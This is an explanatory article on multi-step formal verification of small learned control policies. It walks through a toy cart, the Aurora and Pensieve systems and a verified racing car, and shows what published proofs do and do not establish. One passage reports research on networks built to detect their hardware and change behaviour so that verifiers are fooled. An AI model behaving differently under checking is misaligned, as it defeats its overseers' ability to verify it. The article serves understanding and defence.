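# What multi-step proofs about small learned policies say about the safety of AI agents

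## What a multi-step guarantee is and how it is obtained

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written specification. Chip makers began using it in routine quality checks in the 1990s. Since about 2019, researchers have applied the same methods to small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, such as one that sets the sending rate of an internet connection or one that picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a video stream. The proofs discussed here cover several decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation in which the network makes the next one, whereas much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single output. These multi-step proofs are among the few mathematical guarantees about what a learned agent does over time, so they have some bearing on AI agents, which are systems built on a large language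 model that act through tools over many steps.

People tend to summarize such a result by saying that the controller is safe. The theorem itself is longer, and any part of it may be weaker than this summary suggests.

### A policy and a single decision

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a single number it receives after every step (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*, *Introduction*). An action can also affect the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. The policy is the mapping from perceived situations to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward. Once training stops, the policy is a fixed function. Verification starts from its final weights and does not use the reward.

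In this line of work, the policy is a neural network that takes a short list of numbers describing the situation and passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the verification tool whiRL, includes a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. When both inputs are 1, the sums in the first hidden layer are 4 and −2, which ReLU turns into 4 and 0. The second hidden layer then yields 0 and 9, and the output is −18.

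A verification query about such a network N has a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The answer is SAT ("satisfiable") if some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)), and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") if none does. Q normally describes behaviour the designer does not want, so UNSAT is the good answer. A SAT answer comes with a concrete input that shows the failure. For example, if the toy network's output is supposed to be always positive, P allows every input and Q is "the output is zero or less". The answer is SAT, with the input (1, 1) as the evidence.

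An UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing can do. This is possible because each ReLU neuron does one of two simple things: it passes its sum on, or it outputs zero. Choosing one of these cases for every neuron makes the whole network a linear function and turns the query into a set of linear inequalities that a computer can settle. The solver works through the combinations of cases, ruling out many at once. This method usually requires P and Q to be built from linear conditions too, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

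A network with one input and one neuron is enough to show the rest. A cart rolls towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d metres, and at each step its policy sets the speed

v = max(0, 0.5d − 1)

in metres per step. That is a ReLU neuron with weight 0.5 and constant −1. At 4 m the speed is 1, at 3 m it is 0.5, and from 2 m inwards it is zero. A cautious designer might want a proof that the cart never drives when it is closer than 2 m. The query has P: d < 2 and Q: v > 0, and the answer is UNSAT, because 0.5d − 1 is negative for every such d. This is a complete proof about every distance below 2 m. Whether the cart hits the wall is still open.

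### States, start states and the environment model

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call such a proof step-wise in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, because it concerns one evaluation of the policy. They point out that a policy can behave well at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run. Ruling this out requires a proof about the policy and its environment together, in a closed loop.

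Researchers usually write the loop as a transition system. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) defines one for learned policies as a set of states S, a set of start states I and a transition relation T. A state is the list of numbers the proof uses to describe the situation at one step, and in that paper it corresponds to the network's input. T is the environment model, which fixes which states may follow a given state and action. Since the policy is a fixed function, the state determines the action, and T can be written as a relation between two states. T(x, x′) is true when the network, given x, produces an action after which x′ may come next. Many states x′ may follow the same x, because the environment need not be deterministic even though the network is. Where researchers cannot describe the environment exactly, they let T allow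 too many transitions rather than too few (an over-approximation).

For the cart, the state is the distance d. The start states are all distances from 4 to 5 m. The environment model is

next distance = d − v + w, with w anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2,

where w stands for whatever the policy does not control, such as a slope or a slipping wheel. Nothing here makes one value of w likelier than another. The proof has to cope with all of them, in any order. The last ingredient is a set of bad states B, here all distances of 1 m or less.

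Amir and colleagues' running example, Aurora, has the same parts on a larger scale. Aurora is a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and the version they checked has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. Its input is a record of its ten latest changes of rate, with three statistics on delay and data loss for each. When Aurora changes the rate, a new set of statistics enters the record and the oldest drops out. Most of T therefore consists of the requirement that two successive states agree on the nine entries they share. The environment determines the new entry. Every state is a start state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation.

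A trajectory is a sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it. A multi-step guarantee is a proof that every trajectory from the start states has a given property, either for a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon, or forever.

### Two kinds of property

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties worth proving about a program into safety properties (something will not happen) and liveness properties (something must happen). For example, "the cart never comes within 1 m of the wall" is a safety property, and "the cart eventually gets to within 3 m" is a liveness property. Amir and colleagues give an example of each for Aurora. The safety property is that it never advises a lower rate while network conditions are excellent, and the liveness property is that it eventually raises the rate if those conditions last.

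Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning, because the good thing may still happen. A finite run can therefore refute a safety property, but only an infinite run can refute a liveness property. Eliyahu and colleagues obtain infinite runs from a finite search by looking for loops, since a run that returns to an earlier state without having met a good one can repeat forever. They also use a weaker form, bounded liveness, in which the good thing must happen by a set step. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, this is a safety property, because a run breaks it at an identifiable point, the deadline.

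### The bounded check

The simplest multi-step method comes from hardware. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, describe it as a search for a counterexample among runs of at most k steps. If there is none, the user raises k and searches again, until a violation turns up or the problem becomes too hard. For a safety property the search amounts to one formula:

∃ x₀, x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

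In words, there are k + 1 states where the first is a start state, each later state can follow the one before it, and at least one is bad. SAT means that the property fails, and the solver returns states that form a counterexample, a concrete trajectory that someone can replay. UNSAT means that no trajectory of up to k steps reaches a bad state, which is already a multi-step guarantee with horizon k.

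The policy appears in T once for every step, whereas the solvers described above take one network and evaluate it once. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore combine copies of the network, all with the same weights, into a single larger network. Each copy takes the state at one step as its input. The condition P requires that the first state is a start state and that each later state can follow from the previous state and the action chosen there. Q requires that some state is bad. The query again has the form that the solver accepts, though each added copy makes it harder to solve.

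Their toy example uses three copies of the network, with six inputs and three outputs in total. All inputs lie between −1 and 1. After a positive output, the two inputs may rise by at most ½ before the next decision, and after any other output they may fall by at most ½. The unwanted event is that one of the three outputs reaches 10. P has to include outputs as well as inputs, since the inputs the second copy may receive depend on the first copy's output.

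Papers can count steps differently, which matters when comparing them. Eliyahu and colleagues number the states from x₁ to xₖ, so their k is the number of copies and their formula has k − 1 transitions. When the unwanted event is an output, as in the toy example, k is also the number of decisions. When it is a position the system reaches after acting, there is one more state than decisions, so eight moves of the cart involve nine distances.

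### The cart, step by step

The bounded check for the cart is small enough to do by hand. At 2 m or more, the speed is 0.5d − 1, so the next distance is 0.5d + 1 + w. Below 2 m, the speed is zero and the next distance is d + w. In both ranges, for the same w, a smaller distance now leads to a smaller distance at the next step. So after any number of steps, the cart is closest if it started at 4 m, the closest start, and w was −0.2 at every step. It is farthest if it started at 5 m and w was 0.2 at every step.

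| Step | Lowest distance (m) | Highest distance (m) | Speed set at the lowest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.70 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.48 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.44 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.41 | 0 |

After seven steps the cart is at least 1.1 m from the wall. The formula is UNSAT for k = 7, so "the distance stays above 1 m for seven steps" is a theorem. For k = 8 the formula is SAT. The counterexample is the left-hand column of distances, where the cart starts at 4 m, w is −0.2 at each of the eight steps, and the cart ends 0.9 m from the wall.

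In the last five of those steps the speed is zero, exactly as the single-decision proof promised. But the policy cannot reverse, so it cannot counter a steady drift of 20 cm per step, and no query about a single decision could have revealed this. A proof that stopped at k = 7 would have been correct but would have given no hint that the property fails at the next step. How long the guarantee lasts also depends on the start states. From exactly 5 m, the worst run passes through 3.3, 2.45 and 2.025 m and takes nine steps to get below 1 m, so the guarantee would last for eight steps if that were the only start state.

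Tracking the lowest and highest distance is a recognised method that Marzari and colleagues call reachability analysis. It computes a set containing every state the system can be in after each step, then checks whether that set includes any bad states. When the state is a single number and the rule preserves order, the ends of the range are exact. When a network has many inputs, the computed set is usually larger than the true one, and the excess tends to grow with each step.

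### Guarantees without a horizon

Many systems run for a long time, so a proof about the first k steps leaves most of the run uncovered. Ordinary induction can cover every step. Lamport used it to show that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. He showed that a condition holds in the initial state, and that any step from a state where it holds leads to another such state. The same argument proves that the cart never gets farther than 5 m from the wall. It starts within 5 m. From any distance between 2 and 5 m, the next distance is at most 0.5 × 5 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.7 m, and from below 2 m it is less than 2.2 m. The 5 m limit therefore holds at every step.

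Induction often fails to prove true properties because the inductive step has to work from every state that has the property, including states that no real run reaches. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes a stronger method for digital circuits, called k-induction, which assumes the property for k states in a row instead of one. The base case is a bounded check that every trajectory from a start state has the property in its first k states. The step is that whenever any k consecutive states have the property, the next state has it too. Together, they prove the property for runs of any length. A solver checks both parts and must return UNSAT for each. The TU Graz lecture slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026) give an example with five states. Four have the property, but one of those four, which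 no run from the start can reach, leads to the fifth. Ordinary induction fails on that unreachable state. Induction with k = 2 succeeds because no state with the property leads into the unreachable state, so two consecutive states with the property never end there.

If the solver returns SAT for the step, the result is inconclusive, because the stretch it found may begin in a state that never occurs. The only option is to try a larger k, which may not help either. The cart can stand at 1.1 m with w = 0 for any number of steps and then slip to 0.9 m, so for "the distance stays above 1 m" the step fails at every k. That property is false, but TU Graz shows that the same pattern can prevent a proof of a true one, when a good but unreachable state can repeat any number of times before it leads to a bad one. Sheeran and colleagues fix this by considering only stretches in which no state occurs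 twice. This restriction guarantees an eventual answer if there are finitely many states. The guarantee does not hold for a policy whose inputs are real numbers, because it has infinitely many states.

Amir and colleagues therefore alternate between the two methods. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their tool whiRL 2.0 looks for a violation within k steps and then attempts a proof by k-induction, stopping when one of them succeeds or time runs out. For liveness, they search for k consecutive states, beginning anywhere, none of which is good. If no such stretch exists, the system can never go k states without a good one. The cart passes this test for "within 3 m of the wall" with k = 4. The induction above already established that the cart starts from at most 5 m, so the longest possible stretch beyond 3 m is 5, 3.7 and 3.05 m, which is only three states. The cart therefore has a liveness guarantee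 with no time limit, although the safety guarantee for the same policy in the same environment covers only seven steps.

Biere and colleagues remark that a system can be correct only with respect to its specification. The cart's specification consisted of its start states, the rule for the next distance and the 1 m limit, and the proof covered seven steps. Saying that a policy "is safe" is short for saying that, given specific weights, start states and an environment model, no trajectory violates a specific property within a specific horizon.

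## Stating exactly what a published proof has shown

The sentence "Researchers verified the Aurora congestion controller" is true but hard to use, because it omits which network they checked, what they required of it, in which situations, and for how many decisions. These details are in the papers, sometimes in an appendix, and they can change what the sentence means. Aurora is a convenient example because its specification is short and two papers report results on it.

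### What "excellent" and "poor" mean

Aurora records three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes, which gives its network 30 inputs. The latency gradient shows whether delays are rising or falling, and is zero when they are steady. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the shortest delay so far, so its best value is 1. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, so it is 1 when every packet arrives and 2 when half of them do. The network's single output raises the sending rate if it is positive, lowers it if it is negative, and leaves it unchanged if it is exactly zero.

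Eliyahu and colleagues had to turn phrases like "excellent network conditions" into ranges for these numbers. Conditions count as excellent if all ten latency gradients lie between −0.01 and 0.01, all ten latency ratios lie between 1.00 and 1.01, and all ten sending ratios equal 1. Poor conditions have the same latency ranges, but every sending ratio is at least 2. They call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc".

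The proofs define "excellent" and "poor" conditions more narrowly than the everyday words suggest. After a single lost packet, conditions are no longer excellent until the step in which it was lost drops out of the ten-step record. Conditions are poor when a link loses at least half of the packets while delays stay within 1% of the minimum, which happens when the equipment along the route has little room to queue packets and drops the excess. None of the Aurora results covers a link with long delays, although a link with long queues and growing delays would also be poor in everyday language, and Amir and colleagues introduce poor conditions as high latency together with high loss. *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), an extended version of their paper, gives the exact formulas in an appendix, and there latency under poor conditions is low.

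### Four properties and their verdicts

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties of Aurora.

| Property | Conditions | Requirement | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual change | excellent | the output is not zero forever | liveness | no counterexample up to k = 10 |
| Eventual increase | excellent | the output is positive at some point | liveness | counterexample at k = 2 |
| Next-step decrease | poor | the output is negative at once | safety | counterexample at k = 1 |
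| Eventual decrease | poor | the output is negative at some point | liveness | no counterexample up to k = 8, timeout at k = 9 and 10 |

In the counterexample to eventual increase, the network keeps lowering its rate on a perfectly clear link until it reaches the minimum and stays there. This behaviour satisfies eventual change, because only an output of exactly zero violates that property. Someone could therefore correctly report that the search found no case of Aurora getting stuck at its current rate under excellent conditions. Most readers would take this to mean that Aurora makes use of a clear link, which is false for this network.

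The two favourable results also do not fully justify the word "eventually". The search misses loops of more than k states and, as Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge, infinite runs that never return to an earlier state. For eventual decrease, they showed that there is no loop of up to eight states in which conditions stay poor and the network never slows down. This is compatible with the failure of next-step decrease, where the network holds its rate at a single decision despite heavy, fluctuating loss.

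Amir and colleagues later returned to Aurora with k-induction and reported proofs of two liveness properties over infinite runs, eventual decrease (k = 5) and eventual increase (k = 2). Each proof also gives a deadline. For eventual decrease, the solver found that no five consecutive states, beginning anywhere, all have poor conditions and an output that is zero or positive. Successive states overlap, so five of them span fourteen measurements. If fourteen measurements in a row are in the poor range, at least one of the five decisions from the tenth measurement onwards lowers the rate. For eventual increase, the same reasoning gives eleven measurements and two decisions.

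Neither theorem sets a minimum size for the change. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), a more recent study that includes Aurora, gives the update rule. Aurora multiplies its rate by 1 + αa when the action a is zero or more, and divides it by 1 − αa when a is negative, where α is a fixed constant. If αa were 0.001 at every step, the first increase would satisfy the formula for eventual increase, but the rate would need almost 700 increases to double.

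### Two verdicts that do not fit together

Eliyahu and colleagues refuted eventual increase at k = 2, while Amir and colleagues report proving the property, "as formulated in" the earlier paper, at k = 2. The two results cannot both hold for the same network with the same numerical ranges and environment model. The counterexample is a loop, so it contains stretches of every length in which conditions are excellent and the output is never positive. On that network, the k-induction query would have returned SAT at every k, so a difference in step counting between the papers cannot explain the conflict.

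The disagreement is only about consecutive decisions. Amir and colleagues accept that Aurora can lower its rate at a single decision under excellent conditions, and they use their tool to compute a limit on the size of such a cut. Their k = 2 proof would mean that the network never goes two decisions in a row without increasing its rate. According to the earlier paper, it can go forever without an increase.

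A difference in the ranges might explain the conflict. The appendix in Amir and colleagues gives the width of the delay range only as ε, without a number. If ε was smaller than 0.01, fewer states would count as excellent and the loop might fall outside them. If ε was larger, the conflict would be worse, since a proof for a wide range also covers every narrower one. But the wording "as formulated in" suggests that ε was the same.

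The weights may also have differed. Both papers describe a network of 48 neurons, but neither establishes that the two teams checked the same trained copy.

A mix-up between properties would also explain the conflicting results. Amir and colleagues write that the earlier paper formulated two liveness properties that its tool could not verify. The two it left open were eventual change and eventual decrease, whereas it had refuted eventual increase. The k = 2 proof may therefore have been a proof of eventual change. Their conference slides list eventual change and eventual increase as separate properties and put k = 2 beside eventual increase, which fits both the refutation and the proof. The formula in the appendix counts against a mix-up, because it requires a positive output, which means an increase. An error in one of the two encodings or in the solver could also explain the conflict.

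The papers, the appendix and the slides do not show which explanation is right. This could be tested easily, because the code and the original experiments are public in an archive titled *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021). Someone could feed the states of the published loop into the network from the later experiments, then check the signs of the outputs and the ranges in the query. If the loop also works there, the theorem is false as stated; otherwise, the two papers are about different networks.

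Until someone does this, a reader should treat eventual increase as unproved for Aurora. The refutation is more credible about its own network than the proof is, because anyone with the weights can replay a counterexample, while a proof by exhaustive search has nothing comparable to replay. But the refutation does not show that every copy of Aurora has the fault. The evidence for eventual decrease is stronger, because one team reports a proof and the other searched for loops of up to eight states and found none.

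### Three answers about slow downloads

Sometimes results only seem to conflict. Pensieve is a policy that picks the resolution for each four-second chunk of a video, and three papers examine whether it picks a low resolution when downloads are slow. One reports a violation of this property, another reports finding no violation, and the third reports a proof that the property holds. All three results can be true because the papers use different formulas to express the property.

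*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), the work from which whiRL grew, contains the strictest version of the requirement. The policy must choose the lowest resolution next if the buffer holds less than four seconds of video and every recent chunk took more than four seconds to download even at the lowest resolution. The paper reports a counterexample at k = 2.

Eliyahu and colleagues checked a weaker property. Their runs begin with a single chunk in the buffer, at the default resolution, which is the second lowest. Every download takes longer than the chunk takes to play. Pensieve satisfies the property if it chooses the lowest resolution at least once in the steps considered. The search found no violation for any k from 2 to 8. By the paper's count, k = 8 corresponds to a 36-second video.

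Amir and colleagues then reported a proof with k = 1, assuming that each four-second chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, which they call realistic. Their appendix adds further restrictions. The buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, the last chunk was at the second-lowest of six resolutions, and the eight recorded download times are all equal. That shared time varies from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 cases. A connection whose downloads alternate between five and nine seconds satisfies the stated assumption, but the proof does not cover it.

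The formula's conclusion is also weaker than its description in prose. As worded, the property is that Pensieve should decrease the resolution, but the formula requires only that some other resolution score higher than the top one. Pensieve could jump from the second-lowest resolution to the second-highest without violating it. The formula also covers only one decision, with a single input and a single output. The result extends to whole runs only because no state of the kind described is bad, so a run that stays among such states cannot contain a bad one.

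### Whether the network checked is the network in use

A proof applies to particular weights, and in this literature they are seldom the weights of the original system. For example, several different networks are called Aurora, and the theorems are about retrained versions. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Jay, Rotman and colleagues, describes the original as a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activation function, which is a smooth S-shaped curve. Marabou, the solver behind whiRL, could not handle tanh at the time, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. Amir and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. Since 32 + 16 = 48, either the shape changed or their description merges the two layers. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and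 Networking* uses another retrained ReLU version, with nine inputs and layers of 128 neurons.

A proof about a retrained copy of a network is evidence that a network of that design can have the property, but it does not show that the original has it, even if both earn about the same reward, which is the usual defence of retraining. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each reached a similar average reward, then searched for the conditions under which each copy fails to slow down despite heavy loss. Some copies failed only when the loss had fluctuated enough that the highest recorded sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, failure depended on the absolute level of the sending ratios. Because copies with similar rewards can fail in different situations, a property can be true of one and false of another.

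Another difference is that Pensieve's original network produces a probability for each resolution, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues trained a version that always takes the resolution with the highest score, to obtain a fixed policy. Suppose that a service instead draws the resolution at random from the probabilities. The later theorem establishes only that the top resolution is not the likeliest, so its probability could be anything below one half. If it were 0.3 at each of eight independent decisions, the chance of choosing the top resolution at least once would be 94%.

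The same question arises for Aurora. Eliyahu and colleagues list it among the deterministic policies, but *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* describes the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution from which the system draws its action. If a deployed version uses the mean as its action, the theorems about the sign of the output apply to its actions. If it draws at random, a positive output does not ensure an increase. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of the actions would be negative.

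Deployed systems may also contain hand-written rules that override the network in certain situations. Eliyahu and colleagues advise caution about their negative results for this reason, since a rule might prevent the failure that the solver found. Positive results need equal caution, because a rule can also override a good decision. The researchers suggest writing such rules into the transition relation, so that the proof covers both the network and the rules.

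### Rounding, solver errors and certificates

Even with identical weights, the running network does not compute exactly what the mathematics describes. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add a neuron's inputs in different orders.

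Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed with full precision, and practically sound if they hold for the rounded outputs of the deployed network. They prove that current methods for obtaining theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis, do not provide practical soundness. They also built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

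These networks were designed to mislead, so the result is most worrying when a network's supplier has a reason to cheat. Ordinary training gives no particular reason to expect such a switch. A milder form of the problem can affect networks that weren't designed to mislead, when a property holds only by a small margin. The Aurora properties depend on the sign of one number, and rounding could turn a tiny positive output into zero. Proving that the output is at least 0.01, for example, would leave room for any rounding error smaller than that.

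The solver itself is a large program and may contain mistakes. A wrong SAT answer is easy to expose, since the counterexample fails when someone runs it. A wrong UNSAT answer looks just like a right one. The remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much smaller program can check. The single-decision query about the cart, d < 2 and v > 0, shows what one might contain. Its one ReLU neuron gives two cases:

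- The neuron outputs zero. Then v = 0, which contradicts v > 0.
- The neuron passes its sum on. Then v = 0.5d − 1. Multiplying d < 2 by 0.5 gives 0.5d < 1, so v < 0, which again contradicts v > 0.

The certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that turn the inequalities into a contradiction. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and repeats the arithmetic. This check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers. A larger network leads to many more cases of the same kind.

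Version 2.0 of Marabou includes a proof module (Wu et al., 2024). The two whiRL papers, both from 2021, mention no certificates, so accepting their UNSAT results means trusting the solver. A certificate for eventual increase would have ruled out solver error as an explanation for the conflict, but the other possible explanations would remain. A certificate confirms only the answer to the query that was posed. It cannot show that the query matches the sentence in the paper, or that the network in the query is the one in use.

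### A form for restating a claim

Most of these problems become visible when a reader rewrites the claim in a fixed form:

*For this network, whose output becomes an action by this rule, from these start states and under this environment model, every trajectory has this property over this horizon, on this evidence.*

Here is the form filled in for the two proofs by Amir and colleagues that no other result contradicts.

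| Part of the claim | Aurora, eventual decrease | Pensieve, slow downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ReLU version, 30 inputs, 48 hidden neurons | version with eight past downloads and six resolutions |
| From output to action | the sign sets the direction of the rate change | the highest score wins |
| Start states | every input | buffer of 4 s, last chunk in the second-lowest resolution, eight equal download times from 4 to 15 s |
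| Environment model | the record of measurements shifts by one entry per decision | plays no part in the one-decision formula |
| Property | of any five consecutive decisions under low delay and at least 50% loss, one or more lowers the rate | the top resolution does not win |
| Horizon | unlimited | one decision, at any such state |
| Evidence | UNSAT from Marabou, no certificate mentioned | UNSAT from Marabou, no certificate mentioned |

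When a paper omits an entry, the restated claim should include "not stated" in its place. For eventual increase, the missing entries are the value of ε and whether the weights match those of the earlier paper. Either could determine whether the property is true.

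## Checking the environment model against the world

A solver can determine whether a property follows from the network, the start states and the environment model. Someone still has to take measurements to check whether that model describes the place where the policy will run.

The theorem covers every trajectory that the environment model allows. It therefore covers every real run if the model allows everything that can happen in the world at each step. If even one possible transition is missing from the model, a real run can leave the set of trajectories in the proof, and the theorem doesn't apply to it from that point on.

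*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a logic that can express this condition as a formula. Program A refines program B if B can reach every state that A can reach, so a safety proof for B also holds for A. The paper uses refinement to extend a proof that a general car controller avoids collisions to a controller that acts on the three outputs of a neural network. Both controllers are programs, but a real hallway is not, so nobody can prove that it refines a model of a hallway. People can only collect evidence that it does.

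### Models that allow too much or too little

An environment model that over-approximates the world allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. A proof in such a model also holds in the world, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may contain a move that only the model allows. An under-approximating model allows only things that can really happen, but not all of them. Its counterexamples are real, but its proofs may not hold in the world because the model may leave out a run that violates the property.

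| The model allows | A proof in the model | A counterexample in the model |
|---|---|---|
| everything real, and possibly more | holds in the world | may be spurious |
| only real moves, but not all of them | may fail in the world | is real |
| some unreal moves, and not all real ones | may fail in the world | may be spurious |

Many models belong in the bottom row because they overstate one thing, such as the size of a disturbance, and leave out another, such as a sensor fault. The method of analysis can also include states that the system cannot reach. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that methods which do this are poor at producing counterexamples, since the violations they find may not be real.

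Widening a model makes a proof more likely to hold in the world, but also harder to obtain. Widening it far enough makes the property false.

### The cart under other disturbances

The cart example from the first section shows how much can depend on one number in the model, the limit on the disturbance w. The cart starts at least 4 m from the wall and must stay more than 1 m away. The limit has so far been 0.2 m per step, and the table shows the results of the bounded check with other limits.

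| Limit on w (m per step) | First step at which the cart can be within 1 m |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.01 | 107 |
| 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 6 |

The policy is the same in every row. With no disturbance, each step halves the gap between the cart and the 2 m mark. From 4 m the cart moves to 3, 2.5 and 2.25 m and never quite reaches 2 m, so the guarantee has no time limit. With a steady push of 5 cm per step towards the wall, the cart is at 1.97 m after five steps. The policy has then cut the speed to zero and can do nothing more, so the cart drifts 5 cm closer to the wall with each step and is at 0.97 m after step 25. Any steady push towards the wall, however small, eventually has the same effect. The guarantee has no time limit only if the disturbance is exactly zero, which never happens on a real floor.

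Suppose the real disturbance never exceeds 0.05 m. The model with 0.2 m is then an over-approximation. Its seven-step proof holds for the real cart, which is safe for 24 steps, and its counterexample at step 8 is spurious because the floor never pushes that hard. Now suppose the real disturbance can reach 0.2 m but the model includes none. The theorem "safe for ever" still holds for the model, but the real cart can break the limit at step 8. A counterexample from this model would still apply to the real cart, because the real disturbance can also be zero. For example, if the limit were 2.5 m, the cart would reach it at step 2 without any push.

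The counterexample at step 8 occurs only if the largest push happens eight times in a row. A slope would produce such a run, but a wheel that slips at random in both directions hardly ever would. The bounded check does not distinguish rare runs from common ones.

### How much environment the Aurora queries contain

In Amir and colleagues' environment model for Aurora, the transition relation contains little beyond the shifting record of measurements. The rest comes from the property, which requires every new measurement to lie in the "poor" range (or the "excellent" one) whatever rate the policy has just chosen, so the policy's action has no effect on what it observes next.

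The theorem is stronger in one respect because it assumes nothing about the capacity of the link, the length of its queues or the behaviour of other senders. If the proof of eventual decrease is right, and the software fills in the record as described and runs the network that the team checked, the property holds on any link.

The theorem does not cover the consequences of the action. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per second and immediately drops any excess. A sender at 250 packets per second has a sending ratio of 2.5, which counts as poor conditions. If it cuts its rate to 190, the ratio falls to 1.9 and conditions no longer count as poor, so the theorem stops applying even though the link still drops 47% of the packets. The sender might keep cutting its rate until the loss stops, or it might return to 250. Only a proof that includes a model of the link could establish which happens.

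The thin model can also produce unrealistic counterexamples. The published ranges treat the three statistics as independent, although two of them come from the same measured delays, so a solver could return a combination that no link produces. The reported failure under excellent conditions, where the network keeps lowering its rate on a clear link, is hard to dismiss as unrealistic. Sending more slowly does not make a clear link worse, so conditions could well stay excellent throughout.

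### A verified car in a real hallway

A richer environment model supports more useful claims, such as "the car does not hit the wall", but the world can differ from it in more ways. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) measured this difference by verifying neural controllers for a small racing car and then driving the car with them.

The car's only sensor is a LiDAR unit, which sends out a fan of laser rays and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The networks in the driving tests take 21 of these distances and set the steering angle ten times a second. The throttle stays constant, and the top speed is about 2.4 m/s. The environment model updates the car's position, speed and heading with standard equations for a vehicle with front steering, on the assumption that the car does not slide sideways. The walls are straight and the corners are right angles,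 so the model can calculate where each ray meets a wall from the car's position and heading.

The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of a hallway and drives for 7 seconds, or 70 decisions, which takes it round a corner and about halfway down the next hallway. The property to prove is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. The team trained twelve such controllers. Their tool, Verisig, proved the property for ten and ran out of time on the other two. About a tenth of the computing time went into the networks and the rest into the model of the car and hallway.

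Each of the twelve controllers then drove ten seven-second runs in a real hallway of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten more in the unmodified hallway. About 90% of all runs with covered surfaces ended without a crash. The ten verified controllers avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs with covered surfaces and in 64 of 100 runs in the unmodified hallway. One of them crashed in all ten of its runs there.

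Ivanov and colleagues trace the crashes to reflections. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor reports open space in that direction, but in the model every ray returns the distance to the wall. The proofs failed to carry over because of this one omission. The rest of the sensing model was fairly accurate, with more than 90% of undeflected rays coming within 5 cm of the prediction. A few faulty rays remained in the covered hallway and caused the crashes there.

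The driving tests are weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than the 90% figure suggests. They counted only collisions, while the theorem guarantees a distance of 0.3 m, so some runs counted as safe may have violated that guarantee. The two controllers without a proof also did well when the surfaces were covered, with 19 safe runs out of 20. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in that setting, but two unverified controllers are too few to show it. The results do support the claim that the model was roughly right when no rays went missing.

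How hard each controller was to verify may have been more informative than whether it was verified. The team used two training algorithms, TD3 and DDPG. In the unmodified hallway, the six TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and the four verified DDPG controllers in only 14 of 40. To verify three of those four, the team had to cut the starting range into slices of 0.2 cm, whereas 0.5 cm was enough for every TD3 controller. The team interpreted the need for finer slices as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. The sample is small, but readers of such a paper should look at how hard each proof was to get.

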